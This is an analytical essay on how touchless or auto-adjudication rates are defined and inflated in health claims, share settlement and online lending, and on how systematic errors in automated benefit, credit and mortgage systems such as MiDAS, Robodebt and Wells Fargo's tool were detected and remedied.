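The touchless rate is the number of items completed without manual handling divided by the number of all items processed. The organisation that publishes the rate usually also decides which items belong in the denominator, what counts as a touch, when to stop counting, and whether to subtract items that staff later have to redo. For example, a claim that an employee approves by clicking a button can count as manual or touchless, depending on how the organisation defines a touch.

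### One million claims, five rates

Suppose a health insurer receives 1,000,000 claims in a month. Its system decides 900,000 of them alone, and staff handle the other 100,000. These include 60,000 expensive claims, which the insurer always sends to staff, and 30,000 in which a clerk only corrects a field, such as a mistyped date, before the system decides. Over the following months, staff reopen 18,000 (2 per cent) of the claims that the system decided alone.

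| How the insurer counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Includes every claim and every kind of handling | 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 90.0% |
| Subtracts the reopened claims | 882,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 88.2% |
| Ignores clerks' corrections | 930,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 93.0% |
| Leaves out claims that always go to staff | 900,000 ÷ 940,000 | 95.7% |
| Leaves out those claims and ignores corrections | 930,000 ÷ 940,000 | 98.9% |

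The same office doing the same work could report a touchless rate anywhere from 88.2 to 98.9 per cent. Each figure has a use. A rate that leaves out the expensive claims suits a manager who wants to know how well the system handles the claims it is supposed to decide, but it would badly mislead someone working out how many staff to hire.

The 88.2 per cent rate also depends on when the insurer calculates it. If only 6,000 of the reopenings have happened by then, the rate is 89.4 per cent.

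Rework can even raise the rate. Suppose doctors resubmit those 18,000 claims instead of staff reopening them, the insurer counts them as new claims, and the system decides them without staff. The rate rises slightly to 918,000 ÷ 1,018,000, or 90.2 per cent, although the insurer has processed 18,000 claims twice.

### What American settlement has to report

Share settlement has some of the best public figures, because a regulator requires them. The SEC's *Straight-through processing by clearing agencies that provide a central matching service*, known as Rule 17Ad-27, requires matching services such as DTCC's to file an annual report. The report must give monthly counts of trades, allocations, confirmations and cancelled confirmations. It must also give the percentage that users affirm on the trade date and the percentage that the service matches and confirms automatically, with the figures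 separated by type of security and type of user.

The rule also requires figures on "manual and automated processes", but it does not define "manual" or require a count of how many processed trades were correct.

In its report for 2025, DTCC put manual submissions to CTM, its matching platform, at under 0.02 per cent of allocations and under 0.15 per cent of brokers' confirmations. It defines a manual submission as one that a firm enters through CTM's user interface. A trade that an employee typed into her firm's software would therefore count as automated if the software sent it to CTM through a direct link. During 2025 DTCC also let small firms upload a file of many trades through the interface, and those trades would count as manual even though nobody typed them in one by one. The figures measure how trades reached CTM, which is at best a rough guide to how much work people did.

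The figures may also omit some trades. They cover trades with DTC, the American depository, in the settlement field, which firms could leave blank during 2025. Firms that left it blank may well be less automated than the rest. But even if 10 per cent of allocations were missing and 1 per cent of those were manual, the overall manual share would be only about 0.12 per cent, so the definition of "manual" probably matters more than the missing trades.

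DTCC counts manual affirmations in a separate table, which includes any affirmation that did not go through its own automatic service. DTCC's report for 2024 lists direct computer links among the ways to use the affirmation system, so affirmations that a custodian bank's software sends through such a link would apparently count as manual too. In April 2026 the automatic service handled only 11 per cent of eligible volume, so most American affirmation is manual by this definition. Almost nothing is manual by the much narrower definition used for allocations.

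Cancellations give some idea of rework, but the share of confirmations entered by hand does not show them. DTCC reports them separately instead of subtracting them from a headline rate. They were generally below 0.5 per cent of confirmations, but reached about 0.7 per cent in April 2025, when markets were volatile. That month brokers cancelled more than four times as many confirmations as they entered by hand, though some of those cancellations may reflect a change of plan rather than a mistake.

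### Health insurers' rates come mostly from software vendors

Health insurers call their touchless rate the auto-adjudication rate. They have no equivalent of Rule 17Ad-27, and most published figures come from companies that sell claims software.

HealthEdge's *How NorthWinds Technology Solutions Reached 90% Auto-Adjudication with HealthRules® Payer AI* describes a customer that handles dental benefits. The title gives a rate of 90 per cent. The summary gives an increase to the "mid-90s", but a later passage presents that as a level NorthWinds is now in a position to reach. The starting rate is the "high 60s" in one place and the "high 60s to mid-70s" in another. Depending on which figures are right, the rate rose by about 15 to 28 percentage points, and the number of claims left for staff fell by between 60 and 85 per cent.

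HealthEdge defines auto-adjudication as processing and paying claims without manual review. It does not explain whether the rate's denominator includes claims that the system rejects for a wrong member number, or how it treats resubmitted claims.

HealthEdge describes how NorthWinds divides the work between software and adjusters. The software examines images such as dental X-rays and recommends approval or denial. The system pays approved claims at once and sends recommended denials to an adjuster, with the relevant areas of the image marked. This protects patients from an automatic refusal, but it also means that NorthWinds could raise its touchless rate by making the software more lenient, and its adjusters would never see the mistaken approvals. HealthEdge gives no error rate for approvals or denials.

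The 98 per cent that CAQH (2025) reports for medical claims is the share sent fully electronically, not the share decided without a person. CAQH lists the insurer's decision as a separate step between the claim and the payment, and its survey covers the messages before and after that step. An electronic claim can still wait two weeks for a nurse to review it, and software can decide a paper claim that the insurer has scanned.

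The share of messages sent electronically varies widely by type. It is only 40 per cent for prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance. Even a rise to 98 per cent would not show that software was making those decisions, because a doctor at the insurer may still need to read an electronic request.

### A lender that counts only completed loans

Upstart, an online marketplace whose software assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91 per cent of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated (Upstart, 2026). Its *2021 Annual Report* gave 69 per cent. Upstart publishes its definition, so its rate is easier to examine than most.

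The denominator of the automation rate contains only loans that borrowers took out. Upstart (2025) reports 428,056 such loans in the third quarter of 2025, equal to 20.6 per cent of the rate requests that the company considered genuine. It must therefore have received about 2.08 million of these requests, of which some 1.65 million did not lead to a loan. Those include requests from people whom the software refused and from people who saw an offer and went elsewhere. The automation rate stays the same regardless of how many applicants the software refuses or how many of those refusals are wrong.

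A slow manual check can raise the rate by driving borrowers away. Suppose 1,000 people accept an offer. The system completes 700 loans alone, while staff ask the other 300 people for more documents. If 230 of the 300 give up, Upstart's method, which counts only completed loans, would give a rate of 91 per cent (700 out of 770), although staff had worked on 30 per cent of the applications. Nothing in Upstart's filings shows that this happens on such a scale, but readers could not tell from the published rate if it did. States' rates of automatic Medicaid renewal have a similar weakness, since they leave out everyone who lost coverage.

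A touchless decision is one with "no human involvement required by the Company". Work by a partner bank's employee or a car dealer would not count as a touch, and neither would the time a borrower spends finding and uploading payslips.

Upstart has also changed where its measure of automation ends. For personal loans, the measure covers everything from the first request until the money goes out. For car loans, it ended when the borrower signed the agreement, both in the *Form 10-K* for 2024 and in the 2025 definition. The 2026 definition ends at approval for car loans and for credit lines secured on a home because, Upstart explains, some places require human action before it can release the money. That is a fair reason to treat these loans differently, but a loan can now count as "fully automated" even if people must work on it after approval. The rate was 92 per cent in the second quarter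 of 2025 and 91 per cent a year later, so the new wording does not seem to have inflated the total.

Upstart makes its rate more meaningful by leaving out its revolving credit line, because each withdrawal after the first approval would otherwise look like another automated loan.

The automated share can also stay the same while the mix of loans changes. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of loans more than doubled and the average loan fell from about $8,400 to $6,700, but the automated share stayed at 91 per cent. If small loans are easier to automate, the share should have risen. Without separate rates for small and large loans, an outsider cannot tell whether the automated share fell for either group.

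### Why managers want the number

The touchless rate measures reasonably well how much labour an office needs, which its manager has to know. If an insurer with a million claims raises its rate from 70 to 90 per cent, staff handle 100,000 claims instead of 300,000. The time they spend falls by less than two-thirds, because the remaining claims are the hardest. At NorthWinds, the last 10 to 15 per cent took a disproportionate share of the cost. Customers also get their answers sooner, and staff can spend longer on the cases that need them.

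Automation also helps when volume jumps. On 7 April 2025 CTM processed more than 3.7 million transactions, nearly twice its daily average for 2024. DTCC reports no disruption, whereas a smaller jump overwhelmed Wall Street's clerks in the 1960s.

The savings can be large. CAQH estimates that spending on the administrative transactions it tracks in American medicine fell by 9 per cent, to $75 billion, while their number rose by 10 per cent, so the average cost per transaction fell from about $1.33 to $1.09. It also estimates that medicine and dentistry avoided $258 billion in administrative costs. That figure is much less certain because it depends on what the work would have cost without automation, and no one would process today's volume of transactions by hand.

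The touchless rate is also useful because an insurer can calculate it every evening, while a proper check of accuracy may take months. If the rate drops from 90 to 70 per cent overnight, a data feed has probably failed and the edits are sending good claims to staff. A sudden rise also needs checking, because an edit may have stopped working.

A sensible manager does not aim for a touchless rate of 100 per cent. DTCC keeps some manual processes because clients need them or because automating them would cost more than it was worth.

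### The errors behind five more points

Using the rate as a target can cause problems. Suppose the insurer with 1,000,000 claims wants to raise its rate from 90 to 95 per cent. Its system already decides 900,000 claims and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, or 4,500. To reach the target, the insurer relaxes some edits so that the system also decides 50,000 claims that used to go to staff. These claims are harder, and the system gets 6 per cent of them wrong, or 3,000.

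| | Claims | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already automatic | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| Newly released | 50,000 | 6% | 3,000 |
| All automatic claims | 950,000 | 0.8% | 7,500 |

The touchless rate rises by five points and the number of automatic errors rises by two-thirds. A manager who looks only at the average sees the error rate go from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, which may not seem alarming. The decision to release the additional claims should depend on their own error rate, which is 6 per cent.

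Even that figure needs to be compared with the number of mistakes staff would have made on the same claims. If staff get 4 per cent wrong, or 2,000 claims, releasing the claims adds 1,000 errors, but if they get 8 per cent wrong, it prevents 1,000. The insurer can find out beforehand whether releasing the claims would add or prevent errors by having staff and the system separately decide the same sample of claims, with an expert settling the disagreements.

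The insurer can then compare the errors with the savings. If a manual review costs $8, releasing 50,000 claims without one saves $400,000. If staff would have got 4 per cent of those claims wrong, the saving is $400 for each additional error. That is worthwhile if a typical error is a $50 overpayment that the insurer can recover next month, but not if the errors are refusals of expensive treatment. The insurer may release the claims anyway, because it keeps the $400,000 while patients bear much of the harm from the mistakes.

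### A wrong denial counts as a success

The numerator of a touchless rate includes wrongful denials as well as correct payments, as long as no employee handled the claim. Michigan's MiDAS would have done very well on this measure, because it made thousands of fraud findings at night without involving anyone. Wells Fargo's mortgage tool was equally efficient, but it refused people who qualified.

Subtracting reopened cases from the touchless rate removes wrong decisions only if people complain about them. If an insurer wrongly denies 10,000 claims and patients appeal 7 per cent of them, about the same share as for Michigan's fraud findings, the insurer reopens 700. The other 9,300 stay counted as touchless, and making appeals harder would raise the rate.

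A doctor who signs hundreds of denials in one batch has touched each of them in a legal sense, and the insurer may rely on that signature in court. For staffing purposes, the insurer could reasonably call the same denials touchless because they take almost no labour. Anyone comparing the two statements would need to know that they define a touch differently.

For share trades, a high rate of automatic matching is at least some evidence of accuracy, because two separate records had to agree.

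### Figures to publish beside the rate

An organisation should start by publishing the definition and the number of items behind the percentage. Small percentages can mislead on their own. DTCC rounds to two decimal places and warns that 0.00 per cent may not mean zero. At that precision, up to 49 manual items in a million would be reported as 0.00 per cent.

Accuracy has to come from checking a random sample of finished decisions, as Medicare does. The organisation should sample approvals and denials separately, because denials are usually much rarer. Suppose the insurer's 900,000 automatic decisions break down like this:

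| Decision | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 855,000 | 1,710 | 0.2% |
| Denied | 45,000 | 2,790 | 6.2% |
| All | 900,000 | 4,500 | 0.5% |

The insurer could truthfully advertise 99.5 per cent accuracy while one denial in 16 was wrong. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include only about 50 denials, perhaps three of them wrong, which is too few to estimate the error rate among denials reliably. A sample of 1,000 denials would include about 62 wrong ones, enough to estimate that the true rate is between roughly 4.7 and 7.7 per cent.

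Reviewers need the underlying records, and they have to judge each decision against the law or the contract rather than the software's instructions. MiDAS followed its instructions, so checking its decisions against them would have missed the errors they caused.

An organisation should measure reopenings over a fixed period, for example as the share of automatic decisions that staff changed within 180 days. Otherwise the most recent month will tend to look best, because its decisions have had the least time to be reopened. The organisation should count a resubmitted claim as a continuation of the old one, and separate the cases it reopened itself from those where a customer had to ask.

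The share of denials that people appeal is best read alongside the share of appeals they win. Few appeals could mean that most denials are right, or that people do not know how to appeal. If the few who appeal usually win, the second explanation becomes more likely, though people with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. Reviewing a sample of denials can settle the matter, because the sample includes people who never appealed.

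Finally, the organisation should break the errors down by group. If half of the 4,500 errors fall on 45,000 claims from one group of patients, that group has an error rate of 5 per cent, ten times the average. The useful groups depend on how the system works. They would include children and adults for a Medicaid renewal system, and people with irregular earnings for an unemployment agency. An insurer could also list errors by the edit that decided the claim, so that its programmers know which rule to examine.

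Rule 17Ad-27 already requires this kind of breakdown for settlement. In 2025 firms submitted less than 1 per cent of all block trades to CTM after the trade date, but about 3 per cent of those in bonds and other debt.

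## How long systematic errors ran and who found them

A touchless rate can stay high while one bad rule causes thousands of wrong refusals, so someone has to notice the fault in another way. The time this takes is called the detection lag. The organisation then needs more time to stop the wrong decisions, tell the public, and compensate people or restore what they lost.

These four intervals have different causes. Better monitoring would shorten the detection lag, but Wells Fargo took more than four years to remove its mortgage error after first noticing it, and a court did not approve damages for Michigan's claimants until more than eight years after MiDAS stopped.

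### Six cases side by side

A failed share trade is a single event and not a systematic error, but it shows how short the delay can be.

| Case | First error | Recognised | Stopped | Public | Remedy | Found through | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trade | Trade date | By the due date, one business day later | Does not apply | Only in market-wide rates | Broker must obtain the shares within about three more settlement days | The other side's record | One trade |
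| Equifax | 17 March 2022 | March 2022, day unknown | Partly 6 April, fully 8 April 2022 | June (mortgage lenders), August (everyone) | Offer to lenders in summer 2022, penalties later | The company itself, method unknown | Under 300,000 scores shifted by 25 points or more; total disputed |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Disputed | August 2015 | By July 2015 | Refunds agreed 2017, damages approved January 2024 | Claimants' lawyers | About 40,000 people |
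| Robodebt | 2015 | Disputed | 2019 | Before it stopped | Settlements in 2020 and 2026 | Recipients and their lawyers | About 450,000 people |
| Wells Fargo | By 2011, perhaps March 2010 | Late 2013 (judged harmless), March 2018 | April 2018 | August 2018 | Payments from 2018, settlements in 2020 and 2022 | Internal review | About 3,200 accounts |
| Medicaid household error | Unknown, perhaps 2014 | August 2023 | By April 2024, in some states only by temporary measures | August 2023 | Coverage restored by January 2024 | Federal regulator | 420,000 to 500,000 people since spring 2023 |

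Equifax's error was detected faster than any of the other systematic errors. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* traces the error to a code change on 17 March, and CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* explains that the company had put "test code" into a live scoring server. According to NewtownPANow (2024), Equifax discovered the error that month, so it did so within two weeks. But it did not even partly correct the error until 6 April, so it apparently supplied wrong scores for at least six days after it knew.

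Wells Fargo's own dates, reported in WFAE's *Miscalculation By Wells Fargo Costs Customers Their Homes*, go back to accounts in foreclosure in March 2010. The bank discovered the error in 2013, less than four years later, but took eight years to understand that it was refusing borrowers who qualified. Eight years seems the fairer measure of the lag, because in 2013 the bank had not recognised that the wrong number had led to wrong decisions.

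The errors in MiDAS and Robodebt are harder to date. Carr describes years of public criticism before Michigan's agency changed MiDAS. A claimant's lawyer who understood the fault could not switch the system off. In Australia, some officials who could have reported the problem with Robodebt helped to hide it.

The start date of the household error is the least certain. GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) puts the number of people who lost coverage at about 420,000, somewhat below CMS's first count. Both counts cover only people states dropped after renewals resumed in 2023. If the error is a decade old, neither includes the people it cut off before the pandemic.

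That case had the quickest remedy, at under five months. CMS could threaten to withhold money from the states, and a state could simply restore a child's coverage. Wells Fargo could not give back a house that someone else had bought. According to WBK, a law firm, the bank first sent homeowners between $5,000 and $15,000, and a later settlement entitled each borrower to between $14,000 and $116,502.

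### What people inside can see

Internal reviewers can examine the code, the data and every decision, which hardly any outsiders can do. But they usually check a program against the organisation's own understanding of the rule, which may be wrong. Illinois officials told GAO that the state had programmed its system to check households because it had not read federal guidance as requiring a check of each person.

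Borrowers in *Ryder et al. v. Wells Fargo* (2021) allege that the bank kept using the faulty software for about two years after the fault was discovered in 2013. They also allege that the bank never reformed its auditing, so related errors went undiscovered until 2018.

Staff who handle cases may see the harm before any reviewer does, as Colorado's eligibility workers did. No good statistics show how often staff warnings expose a faulty rule, but there are figures on how fraud by employees is detected. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audit 15 per cent and management review 13 per cent. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent.

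Automated monitoring found frauds sooner, but it accounted for no more than 5 per cent of discoveries. The frauds it caught had run for a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those found through tips, 18 for those found by external audits and 24 for those the police reported to the organisation. Colleagues can report anything that seems odd, including patterns that nobody thought to include in a monitoring program.

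Fraud and systematic errors are only partly comparable. Most people recognise theft when they see it, but a wrong rule looks like ordinary work. However, thieves usually conceal what they do (ACFE found no concealment in 11 per cent of cases). Even so, the median fraud lasted 12 months and only 5 per cent lasted more than five years. Wells Fargo's error ran for at least seven years without anyone having to falsify a document.

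Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or similar reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, though organisations with such channels are probably better run in other ways too. Employees who do not use a formal channel most often tell their direct supervisor. That may work when a colleague has claimed false expenses, but a supervisor in a benefits office may have no more power to change the software than the caseworker who reports the fault.

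### Complaints, lawsuits and outside observers

Each complaint describes what happened to one person, so an organisation has to connect similar complaints to find a systematic error. CFPB (2025) found that Equifax was badly equipped to do this. Equifax used generic codes for consumers' disputes and had no code for the complaint that a deleted error had come back. It also had no process for identifying repeat disputes, and had to search several systems to reconstruct a person's earlier ones. Even a good complaints system would probably have missed the 2022 scoring fault, because it did not show up in credit reports.

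Lawyers can demand documents that a complainant never sees. In Michigan, claimants' lawyers discovered that the state had no evidence for its accusations. But a lawsuit needs someone who already suspects a fault and can pay to pursue it. The main class action against Wells Fargo began in December 2018, four months after the bank had disclosed its error, so the lawsuit increased the compensation but did not uncover the error. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed for borrowers who had lost their homes, and noted in its *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020) that many of them could not have afforded to develop the evidence or hire the experts.

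Auditors can examine a whole agency, but what they find depends on what they look for. Michigan's auditors looked for missed overpayments before MiDAS, and had to ask a different question to find the unanswered calls after it was introduced.

A regulator that supervises many agencies can compare them. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families suggested a test that compares results for children and adults. The test is more revealing across many states, because officials inside one state might think its figures are normal.

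CMS needed data from the states to compare them this way. Congress required states to submit monthly reports for April 2023 to June 2024, and CMS officials told GAO that these had helped reveal problems. In Ohio, for example, the reports showed a growing number of appeals that took more than 90 days, which the state traced mainly to one county. CMS later told states to keep reporting.

The regulator learned of suspicious terminations in Texas from advocates and others. It then found that system errors there had cut off about 100,000 eligible people. The system had dropped some of them without processing the forms they had returned.

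Journalists can combine the stories of people who have never met and publish documents that staff leak, such as the Cigna spreadsheet. They can seldom see the full records, and they cannot order a correction, as Colorado's slow response to the *Denver Post* showed.

### How few people appeal

An appeal produces better evidence than an ordinary complaint, because someone decides the case again and records the result. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives figures for plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people buy their own insurance. Insurers denied 20 per cent of all claims in 2024. For claims from doctors and hospitals in the plans' networks, the figures were:

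| Stage | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 451 million | |
| Denied | About 85 million | 19% of those received |
| Appealed to the insurer | At least 262,982 | 0.3% of those denied |
| Denial upheld | 165,863 | 66% of appeals, according to KFF |

The totals in the table give 63 per cent upheld, so KFF probably left some insurers out of its calculation. Either way, insurers reversed roughly 90,000 to 97,000 denials, or about one in 900.

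Many of the other denials were probably right. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5 per cent were lack of medical necessity. If a doctor's office corrects a claim and sends it again, and the insurer then pays, KFF's figures do not count the claim as denied.

Another reason so few patients appeal is that many do not know their rights. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer may be able to take the case to an independent reviewer, but in a 2023 survey only 34 per cent of marketplace enrollees knew they had this right. Enrollees filed at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, equal to about 4 per cent of the denials that insurers had upheld. CMS withholds small numbers, so KFF could not calculate how many succeeded.

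The data are too coarse to locate a faulty rule. Insurers report their reasons for denial separately from the services they denied, and 36 per cent of the reasons are listed as "other". Denial rates range from 3 to 36 per cent across insurers, a difference a regulator could investigate. KFF says the federal government has not so far used the data for oversight.

### What a 90 per cent reversal rate means

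Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, and patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. These are roughly the proportions that critics cite against UnitedHealth. The reversal rate is 90 per cent, but patients appealed only 0.2 per cent of the denials. The error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99.98 per cent, if every one was wrong.

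Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who appeals. Among the appeals, wrong denials outnumber right ones by 9 to 1. If people with a wrong denial are *r* times as likely to appeal as people with a right one, the ratio among all denials is only 9/*r* to 1. Assuming that every appeal reaches the correct answer, this gives:

| How much likelier a wrongly refused person is to appeal | Error rate among all denials |
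|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 81 times | 10% |

A 90 per cent reversal rate on appeal can occur even when the overall error rate is fairly low, but only if people are extremely good at judging which denials to fight. That is possible in health insurance, where doctors' offices handle many appeals and can pick the strong ones.

Michigan is a rare case where appeals can be compared with the remaining findings, because the agency later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Judges had upheld 8 per cent of the computer's findings on appeal, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those that nobody had appealed. These figures are consistent with wrongly accused people being about twice as likely to appeal as the others. The appeals were a good guide to the other cases, and a running count of the judges' rulings would have justified reviewing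 every case.

A denial reversed on appeal may have been correct on the evidence available at the time. The patient may have since sent a missing record, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth contesting. An upheld denial can also be wrong if the second reviewer applies the same faulty rule. KFF cites a study of four states in which independent reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they considered. Insurers had usually already upheld those denials on appeal.

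Appeals also reveal almost nothing about false approvals, because people who are wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. According to GAO, a defect in California's system kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after the state should have removed them.

### What a review of 300 files can find

A random sample includes people who never appealed and people who gained from a mistake. But if a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* files includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 files:

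| Share of decisions affected | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three | Files needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 19% | About 600 |
| 0.05% | 14% | 0.05% | About 6,000 |

At an agency that makes a million decisions a year, the smaller fault harms 500 people, and six out of seven reviews would miss it.

As with Medicare's sample, reviewers can find an affected file without recognising a pattern. Suppose another 3 per cent of decisions contain ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped income. A review of 300 files would find about nine of those and one or two errors caused by the fault. If the reviewers only count errors, they will report an error rate of about 3.5 per cent. To identify the fault, they have to trace each error to the rule or data that caused it, then search for other decisions with the same cause.

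A targeted sample needs far fewer files, but a reviewer has to think of checking the right group. Suppose a fault affects half of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the caseload, or 0.5 per cent of all decisions. Ten files from that group would include about five wrong decisions, and the pattern would be hard to miss. In Medicaid, families with wages between the adult and child income limits could have been such a group.

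### Why some faults last longer than others

Errors in share trades are easier to find and fix than those in the other cases, because the buyer keeps its own record, knows exactly what should arrive, and can demand it from a broker who has to pay for the correction. Parents affected by the Medicaid household error had no separate calculation to compare with the state's and could not see how the computer treated their children, and the state spent less when it dropped a child. Wells Fargo's borrowers were in much the same position, since they could not see the fees in the calculation and the bank lost very little by refusing them.

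The second record seems to matter most, but it has to measure the same thing as the first. MiDAS and Robodebt both had a second record of earnings, but those records covered longer periods than the claimants' own reports. Matching works for share trades partly because a mismatch between the records holds up the trade until someone resolves it.

Being able to see the rule helps people find errors, though publishing the law is not enough. The federal regulation on renewing each person separately was public throughout, but families, and apparently some state officials, did not know that the computers were not following it.

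Whether an error costs the organisation money explains less than it seems to about how long the error runs. California's defect cost public money, and so did the programming mistake that made Michigan's later fraud penalties too low for 20 months. People notice a loss only if they expect a different figure. In a programme as large as Medicaid, the cost of 175,000 extra people can look like normal spending, and the federal government pays much of it.

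The clearest counterexample is Equifax, which found its fault within two weeks even though consumers had no second record of their scores and could not see the formula, and the fault did not immediately cost the company much. A likely reason is that the fault began suddenly, with a code change, so the company could compare new scores with those from the day before. Wells Fargo's error and the household test seem to have been present from early in their programmes, so there were no earlier correct results to compare.

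Even a sudden change in results does not guarantee that someone will find the error. Michigan's income from fraud penalties jumped after MiDAS started, and the state had reason to welcome the extra money.

With so few cases, these explanations are at most plausible, and the cases are not a fair sample. The public rarely hears about a fault that a programmer notices and corrects on its first day. Known cases therefore understate how often internal review works and overstate the role of lawsuits and the press, which create publicity. ACFE's figures have a similar gap because they include only detected frauds.

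Undiscovered faults are missing too, and some may have run longer than any known case. Their absence also makes recent faults look quicker to detect. A fault that began in 2022 and is known by December 2026 took at most five years to find, while one that began in 2014 could have taken twelve. The household error might still be undiscovered if Congress had not required states to report their renewals every month after the pandemic.
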